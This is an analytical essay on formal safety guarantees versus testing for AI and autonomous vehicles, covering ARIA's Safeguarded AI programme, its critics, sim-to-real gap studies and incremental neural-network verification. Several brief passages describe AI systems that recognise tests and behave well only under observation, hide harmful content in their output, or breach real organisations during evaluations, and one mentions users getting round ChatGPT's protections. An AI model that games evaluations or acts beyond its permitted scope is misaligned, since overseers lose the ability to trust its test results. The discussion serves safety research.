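Dalrymple and colleagues see some value in testing. They say that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The formula for clean test campaigns gives about 63% confidence in that conclusion. Their main concern is that the estimate applies only while conditions stay the same. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

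They expect this problem to be worse for very capable systems, because powerful AI will create new situations, so developers should assume that distribution shift will occur. Attackers will also look for inputs that the testers missed. Users got round ChatGPT's protections within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it, in which case more tests of the same kind would not expose it.

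Dalrymple states the alternative as a formula. A test estimates how often a system gives unsafe answers to a finite set of questions. He would prefer a guarantee of the form

for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p,

where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Unlike an average, this guarantee can't hide a rare condition in which the system always fails, as long as I includes that condition.

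A verifier that checks every action also has an advantage over a test when a system might behave well only under observation, because an unsafe action fails the check whether or not the system knows it is being observed. These are good reasons to distrust a clean test record, but they don't show that a proof would be more trustworthy. Somebody has to choose I and build the world model, and if drivers became more aggressive, a proof would go out of date as easily as a test result.

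### ARIA's plan and how it changed

Dalrymple wrote his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million.

The original plan was to build "gatekeepers". General AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that were easy to verify. A small, verified program would check the proofs. Dalrymple organised the work around three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system could not compete with ordinary AI, and that nobody would use such a system even if it could compete. To test the second claim, a machine-learning team was to train a controller that had a proven bound on its failures and outperformed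 uncertified controllers in simulation. Possible uses included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that the world could use powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees until it had defences against rogue AI. In his model, rival developers might rationally agree to cooperate if that took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn. In a later revision, he relaxed the technical standard for the machine-learning work to allow some estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of infinite computing power.

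ARIA cancelled the main phase of that work in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because general models would soon have many of the skills a dedicated team was meant to develop.

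Early the next year, ARIA also dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects continued. The agency had wanted to show a safer way to deploy AI than open access to general models, but it said fast progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. She considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that ran until 1 July 2026 sought teams to verify security-critical components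 and other teams to attack them. The programme still aims to work on grids and other physical systems later.

These changes don't show that the original idea fails. ARIA cancelled the experiment that would have tested whether a provably safe controller can compete, so the programme has no result on that question. ARIA based its decision on a forecast about general models. That forecast is more convincing for proof search than for world models, which the machine-learning work was also supposed to help experts build. HASH, a company that ARIA funds to work on drug supply chains, notes on its page *Safeguarded AI* that the second thesis stepped back from learned world models, and is continuing that research itself.

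The political part of the plan is clearly weaker, because it needed developers to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The move to software is harder to interpret. ARIA cites the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback in information technology, but a sceptic could reply that software is also where formal models match reality best.

### The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

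*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where the dangers are. Engineers who verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, showed that the program was free of certain internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that proofs about physical outcomes would be very valuable, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would probably already be selling machines that came with them.

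Dickson's hardest case is biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that DNA synthesisers could provably refuse to make certain pathogens. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body, roughly 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed data about the body at the start, which nobody can collect. Dickson doesn't expect AI to solve this in time, because an AI with a human expert's abilities would face problems that human experts have already worked on for decades.

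Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software by generating random inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world and that the verifier is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

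He also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat the model's rounded arithmetic as exact. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe. He argues that explicit software will perform worse than machine learning at some tasks, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

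### Probabilities instead of certainty

Dickson accuses the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero, and says he would find a claim about rough estimates much more reasonable. The reply points out that some guarantees fall between these extremes, such as a proven 1% limit on the chance that a component overheats. This answers the accusation, because the 2024 paper explicitly allows such limits.

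It doesn't answer his complaint about models, because the limit holds only in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how much of a guarantee survives if the model may be wrong. If its probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

A controller that issues a command every 0.1 seconds takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 96% for one hour and 70% for ten. To get 99% for an hour, ε has to be below about one in 3.6 million. The value of ε has to come from measurements of how well the model matches the world, because a proof can't supply it.

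Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. The reply accepts that they might, and argues that a system could stop or hand over to a backup controller unless it passes a new verification in time, as in the black-box Simplex architecture. Short periods make each proof easier, but 3,600 one-second guarantees multiply to the same 96% unless observations in between reveal that the model has gone wrong, so the reply's argument depends on a good monitor.

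### Models that are right without being exact

The objection about initial conditions has a better answer, sound over-approximation, in which the model includes everything that can happen and some things that can't. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The cruise-control proofs similarly start from a range of positions and speeds, so nobody has to measure them exactly.

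*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the same idea to viruses. The verifier would compare every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. It would model each pair within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius and reject the sequence if any pair could let the virus into a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would avoid simulating the body's 36 trillion cells.

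It is a good answer to the claim that only a complete simulation would be enough, but it doesn't show that the smaller model can be built. That model has to be correct about proteins nobody has seen before, and by the reply's own account, its wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current capabilities. The check also covers only whether a virus can enter a cell, while the 2024 paper's own specification for DNA synthesis includes toxic substances, which can kill without infecting anything.

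A world model can treat people in a similar way, by listing what they might do without predicting what they will do. This works for a pedestrian, whose running speed is limited, but works badly for someone reading advice, who could do almost anything with it. A verifier would therefore have to reject nearly all advice. The reply accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for domains with chaotic dynamics, which is a large concession given how many people use AI through chat.

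Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a world model good enough to find one plan that works may not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every route to harm. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be spread across billions of weights that nobody can audit.

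### Whether moving the problem helps

The reply to the charge that the framework only moves the problem is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them. This is true, but threat modelling also makes them explicit. A proof adds certainty about what follows from the assumptions, and the value of that certainty depends on where the risk comes from.

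Suppose the world model is wrong on 1% of journeys, and tests show that the system fails on at most 0.1% of journeys when the model is right. The total risk is at most 1.1%. A proof that the system never fails when the model is right would lower that limit only to 1%, so engineers would do better to improve the model. If the model is wrong on only 0.01% of journeys, the same proof lowers the limit from 0.11% to 0.01%, an elevenfold improvement. Hatfield-Dodds is probably right about new biology, where errors in the model would account for most of the risk. For a braking controller on a closed track, a proof is probably worth the effort.

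A verifier can check a plan or a program that an AI has produced without analysing the AI's weights, which partly answers his point about the size of networks. But a network that controls a machine directly still needs a safeguard or a proof of its own.

### Narrow uses and cheaper proofs

Supporters of the proposal also argue that it can be useful long before it covers all of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with remote off-switches, verified replacements for old software, and machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. The best evidence comes from HACMS, a DARPA programme. Ammann recounts that verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

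Even in this area, the models leave things out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a machine is the one the proof describes. The reply proposes cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

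Verified infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, whatever its goals, but it would not make the AI itself safe. Hatfield-Dodds already supports verification as one part of a portfolio, so on narrow uses the two sides mostly disagree about how much to promise.

The claim that AI makes proofs easier to produce has gained the most support since 2024. The reply cites scores rising from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and Claude Code later wrote the proofs for ScenicProver's drone in minutes. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, but he doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications. On that point, the reply offers mainly early research and a comparison with programming assistants. Ammann herself expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions,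 which people have to audit carefully.

An AI that helps with this work might also hide something harmful in its output. The reply suggests accepting a solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. World models don't have a single correct form, so people would still have to read them.

### Results that would change minds

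Sceptics should take guarantees more seriously if a learned controller ran a real physical system and kept its failure rate within a limit that its developers had published in advance, with an independent body counting the failures. If the limit were one failure in 10,000 runs, about 30,000 runs without a failure would support it at 95% confidence. The runs would have to include conditions that the developers hadn't used to build their model, and the controller would have to perform at least as well as an uncertified one. Such a test would go further than the simulated demonstration that ARIA cancelled.

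A blind test could run the virus check on sequences its builders had never seen. If the check accepted even one virus known to infect human cells, it would be unsound. The share of harmless sequences it rejected would show how much useful work it blocks.

Supporters should reconsider if proofs took almost no effort to produce and verified systems still failed about as often as others, because of things left out of the models used to verify them. The teams that ARIA wanted to recruit to attack verified software could provide early evidence. If they succeed mainly through the hardware or missing assumptions, Hatfield-Dodds's objection will hold even for software. If they fail, the case for verified software will be stronger, but electricity grids and viruses will still need separate tests.

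## Whether the environment model and the requirement match reality

The dispute about guarantees for advanced AI is hard to resolve partly because nobody has built the world models it concerns. Car simulations are easier to check because engineers can run a scenario in a simulator, repeat it with a real car on a test track, and compare the results.

### Seven scenarios on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for the earlier scenario in which Apollo 3.5 turns right while a pedestrian crosses. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and rebuilt it in a simulator. The pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, hesitates in the road, then walks on. The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

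Of the seven cases tested on the track, two had violated the requirement in simulation and five had satisfied it. Three of those five were similar to cases that failed. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of the car. The results of the 23 runs are below.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

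On the track, the car failed in 62.5% of runs of cases that had failed in simulation, once by colliding with the dummy, and passed in 93.3% of runs of cases that had passed. This is a good result for a method of choosing track tests, because only 2% of the simulated cases failed and a team choosing tests at random would probably have seen few failures.

The track results are much weaker evidence that a simulated pass means the car is safe. Even if the 23 runs were independent, the share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere between about 24% and 91%, and the failure rate among simulated passes could be as high as 28%. The failure rate among passes matters more because most cases pass in simulation. If one in 15 simulated passes and 62.5% of simulated failures failed on the track, the overall failure rate would be 7.8%, about four times the simulator's 2%, and most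 of the failures would be in cases that had passed in simulation. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the team deliberately chose some passing cases close to failures.

The run that contradicted the simulator is also a problem for anyone who relies on safety scores, because the simulated distance didn't suggest that this case needed more attention than the others. In simulation, the car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, the second-largest minimum distance of the seven cases. On the track it came within 1.94 metres, although in another run of the same case the minimum was 5.73 metres.

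Some of the differences came from the test equipment. The dummy's motor could not start automatically at the right moment, so somebody had to trigger it by hand after a countdown. To separate such errors from those of the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. On a measure that counts a metre of displacement the same as a second of delay, the simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 at their worst, but only by about 1 on average over the whole path. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from one another, though less.

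They suggest several causes. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated laser sensor produced fewer points, and Apollo ran on different hardware, which changed the timing. They conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough on its own to support guarantees about the real car.

### When the sensors are the problem

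Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated which parts of a simulation make its results differ from reality. They used a small car in two rooms, which let them replace one part of the simulation at a time. In one setup, the real car drove on the real floor but received simulated sensor data. In another, it received real sensor data with only the obstacles added by computer. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a more conventional system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

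On an easy course nothing failed in any setup. The numbers of failed runs elsewhere were:

| Course and driving system | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder course, camera network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
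| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation gave badly wrong results in three of these four comparisons. On the harder course, the camera network failed in simulation but worked in real runs, while the depth-sensor system passed in simulation but failed half its real runs. Using a real car with simulated sensors didn't improve the camera network's performance. Using real images did, which is unsurprising because the network was trained on them.

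Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the depth-sensor system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. It passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its earlier failures came from perception. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, travelling 30% farther with the same throttle settings and turning left 45% more tightly. Those errors didn't change the results on this course, presumably because the controller keeps correcting the car's path. A simulator can therefore be good enough for testing a planner but useless for testing the camera.

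The test engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) make the same distinction. They judge a simulator by what they want to test with it, and consider perception particularly hard to test because lighting, shadows and reflections take a lot of resources to reproduce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar problem with a robotic arm for catching space debris. The arm had 20 formal requirements on matters such as where the gripper touches the object and how hard it presses. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

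A test with a small car in two rooms provides little evidence of how often simulators mislead car manufacturers, and larger studies rarely report the numbers needed to work that out. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed or how often a person had to take over. Many compared images instead, but a more realistic image may not change how the car behaves. A small timing error, however, can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time.

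### Adding the measured gap to a guarantee

If engineers know how wrong a model can be, they can allow for it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, draw N situations at random, try each on the real machine and in the model, and record the largest difference, Λ. With confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N,

the next difference will be no larger than Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the formula for clean test campaigns again, with "a larger difference than any so far" in place of a failure.

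The GoMentum runs show what this involves, if we pretend for the moment that they were independent random draws. The worst shortfall was 5.85 − 1.94, or 3.91 metres. With N at 23 and 95% confidence, ε is 12.2%, so the next run would come at most 3.91 metres closer to the pedestrian than its simulation, with a probability of at least 87.8%. To keep 2.5 metres on the track, the car would have to keep about

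2.5 + 3.9 = 6.4 metres

in simulation. None of the seven cases met that standard, since the best of them had a minimum of 5.95 metres.

Suppose engineers improve the car until it keeps 6.4 metres in each of 3,000 random simulated runs. The simulated failure rate is then below 0.1%, and adding the 12.2% for the gap gives a limit of 12.3% for the real car, at 90% confidence. Three million simulated runs would lower the limit only to 12.2%. To lower it further, the engineers need more track runs. About 300 would reduce the gap's 12.2% to 1%, and about 3,000 to 0.1%, though a larger sample may also contain a larger worst difference and so require a wider margin.

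Akella and colleagues apply the method to single steps. They compare where a robot is after a tenth of a second with where the model predicted it would be, then add a random error of up to Λ to every step of the model and test the controller against that. They report that controllers checked this way steered a four-legged robot and small wheeled robots around obstacles without further tuning. Single steps are quick to measure, but the guarantee has to cover a whole run. If the error in each of 50 steps can exceed Λ with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%. To limit that chance to 1%, engineers need about 15,000 measured steps. A robot takes that many in 25 minutes, but the formula requires independent steps, and successive steps resemble each other.

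It also requires measurements from a fixed distribution that matches the situations the machine will meet in use. Akella and colleagues assume such a distribution exists and expect much of the future work to be constructing one for each machine. For the braking car, measurements on dry roads give a Λ that is valid only for dry roads. Conformal prediction has the same weakness because it also relies on measurements that match the conditions of use.

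A single Λ can also be larger than necessary much of the time, because a model is usually more accurate in some situations than in others. It may predict gentle braking to within a few centimetres but a skid only to within several metres. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) therefore lets the permitted error depend on the state and the command. It also accounts for randomness. With a controller from earlier work that had ignored randomness, the simulated robot collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

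However, they measure the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and assume that the simulator itself is close to reality. They rely on a simulator because they need a lot of data to estimate the average next state for each combination of state and command. Suppose positions vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and engineers want the average to within 5 centimetres with 99% confidence. The inequality used in the paper then requires 400 trials per combination. With 1,000 states and ten commands, that makes four million trials, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real car.

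Engineers who need only an average need fewer real runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, a method that uses paired real and simulated runs to correct a simulated estimate. Suppose the car's minimum gap averages 9 metres over 100,000 simulated runs, and in 50 paired runs the real car came 0.6 metres closer on average than its simulation. The corrected estimate is 8.4 metres. This works well if the simulator's errors are similar from run to run. It helps little with rare crashes, because 50 real runs may not include any.

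### AI models that recognise tests

A language model, unlike a car's software, might behave differently because it has worked out that its environment is simulated. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well be better at this.

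A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently during it. If it does, the gap between test and reality depends on whether the model judges that it is being tested. Developers would then have to compare its behaviour in tests and in real use, on tasks where it can't tell the two apart.

Developers can also be wrong about which environment they are using. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

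### Why nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian"

Even with a perfect simulator, engineers would still have to define the requirement. For a network that detects pedestrians, the obvious requirement is to report a pedestrian exactly when the image contains one. To prove that the network meets it, engineers would need a formula that takes the 1.8 million numbers in a camera image and is true if the image contains a pedestrian and false otherwise.

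Nobody knows how to write a formula that determines from pixel values whether an image shows a person. The same person produces very different values at noon and at dusk, from the front and from the side, or half hidden behind a parked van. If engineers could list rules that covered all these cases, they wouldn't have needed to train a network. If they used a second network as the formula, a proof would only show that the two networks agree.

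In some cases, no formula over an image's pixels can determine whether it shows a pedestrian, because the image is only evidence of what is in the street. For example, the manufacturer of the GoMentum dummy designed it to look like a person to a car's sensors. If the design succeeds completely, the dummy and a person can produce the same image, and any formula over the pixels would classify both the same way.

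Seshia and colleagues suggest instead writing the requirement for the whole vehicle, as φ does with its minimum gap, or at least for a part of it whose behaviour people can specify precisely. Missing a pedestrian then counts as a failure if it causes the car to come too close. The same mistake may not matter if the pedestrian is on the far pavement and walking away.

Seshia and colleagues think an approximate requirement could be enough for testing the network itself, and suggest that software could infer one from examples of the system's behaviour. Such a requirement can help engineers find suspicious images, but it is a poor basis for a proof, because if the system often misses cyclists, the inferred requirement may treat missing them as normal.

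System-level requirements can also be wrong, even when they only specify a distance. The GoMentum requirement measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. At 2.4 metres from the centre, a pedestrian in front of the car is 30 centimetres from the bumper, while one beside it is almost 1.5 metres from the side. Both violate the requirement, and Fremont and colleagues saw violations on the track that were not near-collisions. They used the centre because their simulator interface measured distance from there. A car that never moves can also satisfy a requirement about distance alone, so engineers need a second requirement that the car make progress.

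The approach is least useful when the learned component's answer is the final output. If a network reads X-rays, there is no later physical result, such as a car's braking distance, to write a requirement for. One could require that patients recover, but recovery also depends on doctors, drugs and the patients themselves, and may take years. A chatbot that gives legal advice has the same problem. People usually test such systems on labelled examples, but these don't define the right answer for a new case.

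### Safety, privacy, fairness and transparency

Safety is the easiest of the usual trust requirements to formalise, at least for machines that move. Engineers broadly agree on what a collision is, and can debate how many metres or seconds of margin to require. There is no similar agreement on a general formula for "harm", which the proposals for advanced AI need.

Privacy has a widely accepted formal version for one purpose, which is publishing statistics or models computed from personal data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. A randomised computation M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

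P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including your record in a dataset can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The US Census Bureau used this definition for its 2020 census. But it wasn't designed to cover privacy violations such as an agent emailing a medical file to the wrong person, so developers need separate rules about who may receive what information.

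Fairness has many formal definitions, and some of them conflict. Suppose a bank uses a network to predict which borrowers will default. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people default, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. One definition requires equal error rates for both groups. The network meets it if it flags 80% of future defaulters and 20% of everyone else in each group.

| | Defaulters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who default |
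|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Group B | 160 | 160 | 50% |

Another definition requires that flagged people be equally likely to default whichever group they belong to, and the network violates it. Half the people it flags in group B would have repaid their loans, compared with a fifth in group A. When default rates differ between groups, no imperfect predictor with any useful accuracy can satisfy both definitions. A verifier can check either one, but people have to decide first which to require.

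There is no accepted formula for transparency. Engineers can formally require a system to record every decision, or to give the same explanation whenever the inputs are the same. A system can meet both requirements and still give explanations that are false or that some readers don't understand.

### Translating rules into logic

Companies already have written rules, and they would like a language model to translate them. Consider a shop's policy: "Customers may return items within 30 days if unopened or faulty." It could mean

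within 30 days ∧ (unopened ∨ faulty)

or

(within 30 days ∧ unopened) ∨ faulty.

The two versions differ for a faulty item on day 31. A solver's deductions will be valid for either version, so using the wrong one produces wrong answers with valid proofs.

Amazon Web Services sells automated reasoning checks for chatbots, and these checks depend on this kind of translation. A language model turns a policy document into logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. Later, a language model translates each of the chatbot's answers into logic, and a solver checks it against the rules. Both translations have to be right. If each is right 95% of the time, both may be right as little as 90% of the time.

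Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", a best-case figure, when it released the product in August 2025. Its researchers later reported soundness above 99% for a method that translates each statement several times and compares the results. Soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the checker fails to confirm. Both figures come from the vendor, and neither accounts for the possibility that the customer approved a wrong version of the policy.

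Researchers without a commercial interest have reported much higher error rates, although on harder or different tasks. When Matthias Cosler and colleagues tested their translation tool nl2spec in 2023, it translated fewer than half of 36 deliberately difficult sentences correctly by itself, and more than four-fifths once users could correct the translation of individual phrases. The language models of 2023 are now out of date, so today's error rate is probably lower. The improvement from user corrections is more interesting, because many of the sentences were ambiguous, and even a better model can't know which meaning the writer intended. The 71% of household hazards that o1's rules caught in the AgentSpec tests doesn't measure translation alone, because o1 may also have failed to identify some dangers.

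These numbers aren't directly comparable. The vendor's figures measure whether a checker approves wrong answers, nl2spec's whether a formula matches a sentence, and AgentSpec's whether the rules stop harm. A fair comparison would test every tool on the same policies, written by people who didn't build any of the tools.

### Experiments that would settle the dispute

In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired runs that test the same driving software in simulation and in reality, with a full table of passes and failures like the one for GoMentum. They want researchers to report false alarms and false passes separately, because a false alarm wastes engineers' time while a false pass can kill someone. They also want researchers to separate routine cases from those close to the limit.

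This is practical for modest claims. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs of cases that pass in simulation would take about 12 half-days after setup. If the cases were a random sample and none failed, the rate of false passes in that scenario would be below 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take the same team well over a century of working days.

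Where the disagreements occur matters as much as how many there are. If nearly all of them are in cases that barely pass, engineers can require a larger margin in simulation and learn something useful about the car from a proof about the model. If they also occur in cases that pass comfortably, as one did at GoMentum, the margin has to be so large that it may rule out normal driving. Engineers would then do better to spend their money on track tests and sensors than on proofs.

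Official tests could supply some of this evidence. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already requires some physical checks of the simulation used in its virtual tests. But it allows idealised perception in those tests, and perception caused the worst disagreements in the indoor experiments. Paired runs with the real camera, in rain and at night, would be much more informative.

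To check a requirement, several teams could independently formalise the same rule and apply their versions to the same recorded journeys. If the versions nearly always agree with one another and with a panel of people who watch the recordings, the rule is ready to be used in formal verification. Where they disagree, somebody has to decide what the rule means before anyone tries to prove that a system obeys it.

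## What remains of a guarantee after the system is changed

When a manufacturer updates the braking car's camera network or controller, the evidence that the car meets φ still describes the old version. The manufacturer can always start again, which works well for a small controller, since the cruise-control proofs took only seconds. Replacing the camera's evidence takes much longer because it requires thousands of simulated runs and days on a test track, and the manufacturer may release updates every few weeks. How much of the old evidence it can keep depends on the kind of evidence and on what the update changed.

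### Starting from the old proof

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) observed in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that a branch-and-bound verifier usually needs almost the same splits for a slightly altered network as for the old one. Their tool, IVAN, stores the tree of splits from the old proof and begins the new proof at that tree's leaves, the cases the verifier managed to prove.

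For example, the small network from the section on proof computed ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), and splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 proved that its output never exceeds 1.5. If retraining multiplies the first term by 1.1, the same two cases give upper bounds of 1.1 and 1, so the claim still holds. By reusing the split, the verifier avoids a failed attempt to prove the claim without it.

Reusing only the list of cases from the old proof is sound because the list covers all the inputs whatever the weights are, and the verifier recalculates every bound with the new weights. If it can't prove a case for the new network, it splits that case further or finds a violation. A poor list makes verification slower but can't lead to a false proof.

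Starting at the leaves of the old proof tree saves about half the bound calculations, because about half the nodes are leaves (173 of 345 in one tree). IVAN saves more by dropping splits that barely helped the old proof and trying the most useful ones first. In its best case, it cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and needed bounds for only 14 of them, which reduced the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

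Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network run faster. They also changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a fresh proof, so a figure below 1 means it was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
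| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The paper reports average speedups of 2.4x for the image classifiers and 3.8x for ACAS Xu. Reuse stops saving time when the change to the network is somewhere between 2% and 10%. At 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof on four of the five image networks, taking 1.75 times as long on one of them, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

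The changes from retraining may or may not fall within that range. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by 2% alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning usually does, but they didn't test any fine-tuned networks. If the manufacturer retrains the network from new random weights, unit 12 in the new network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the old one, so the old tree is useless.

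The same group had earlier reused parts of a proof. Some verifiers work through a network layer by layer and enclose the possible values at each layer in a shape. If such a verifier proves that every point in a shape at, say, the third layer leads to a correct output, it can settle any later question whose values at that layer fit inside the shape. After the network is updated, the verifier must recheck the shape only once for all the questions that use it. This suits tasks such as checking an image with a patch in each of hundreds of positions. According to Ugare and colleagues, the method works only for certain kinds of input change and only with verifiers that may return "unknown".

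Some ways of speeding up verification don't work after a network is retrained. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of unit states that the verifier has shown to be impossible, such as units 3 and 8 both being on. Skipping these combinations in later questions made verification up to 1.9 times faster. But their soundness proof requires the same network and a question at least as narrow as the old one. The method therefore helps if engineers lower the car's top speed and check again, but not if they extend the permitted conditions or retrain the network, after which units 3 and 8 may well both be on. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reuses the leaves of a search tree between questions about one unchanged network.

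### Proving that little has changed

Engineers can also keep the old proof and show that the new network behaves almost like the old one. Suppose a controller must command at least 4 m/s² of braking whenever the gap is short, and engineers have proved that the old network always commands at least 4.3. Its output stays 0.3 inside the limit. If the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most 0.2 on every input in this range, the new network commands at least

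4.3 − 0.2 = 4.1 m/s².

The requirement still holds, with a margin of 0.1. If the next update could differ by another 0.2, the guaranteed braking drops to 3.9 and the engineers need a new proof. They may be able to delay that proof by comparing each update with the original network, since successive changes can partly cancel out.

Differential verification bounds how much a network's output can change after an update. It analyzes the difference between the old and new networks directly, because bounding each network separately and subtracting the ranges can give much looser bounds. For example, if a unit multiplies an input x, between 0 and 1, by 2 before the update and by 2.1 after it, subtracting the formulas gives 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1. The separate ranges, 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, would allow a difference anywhere from −2 to 2.1.

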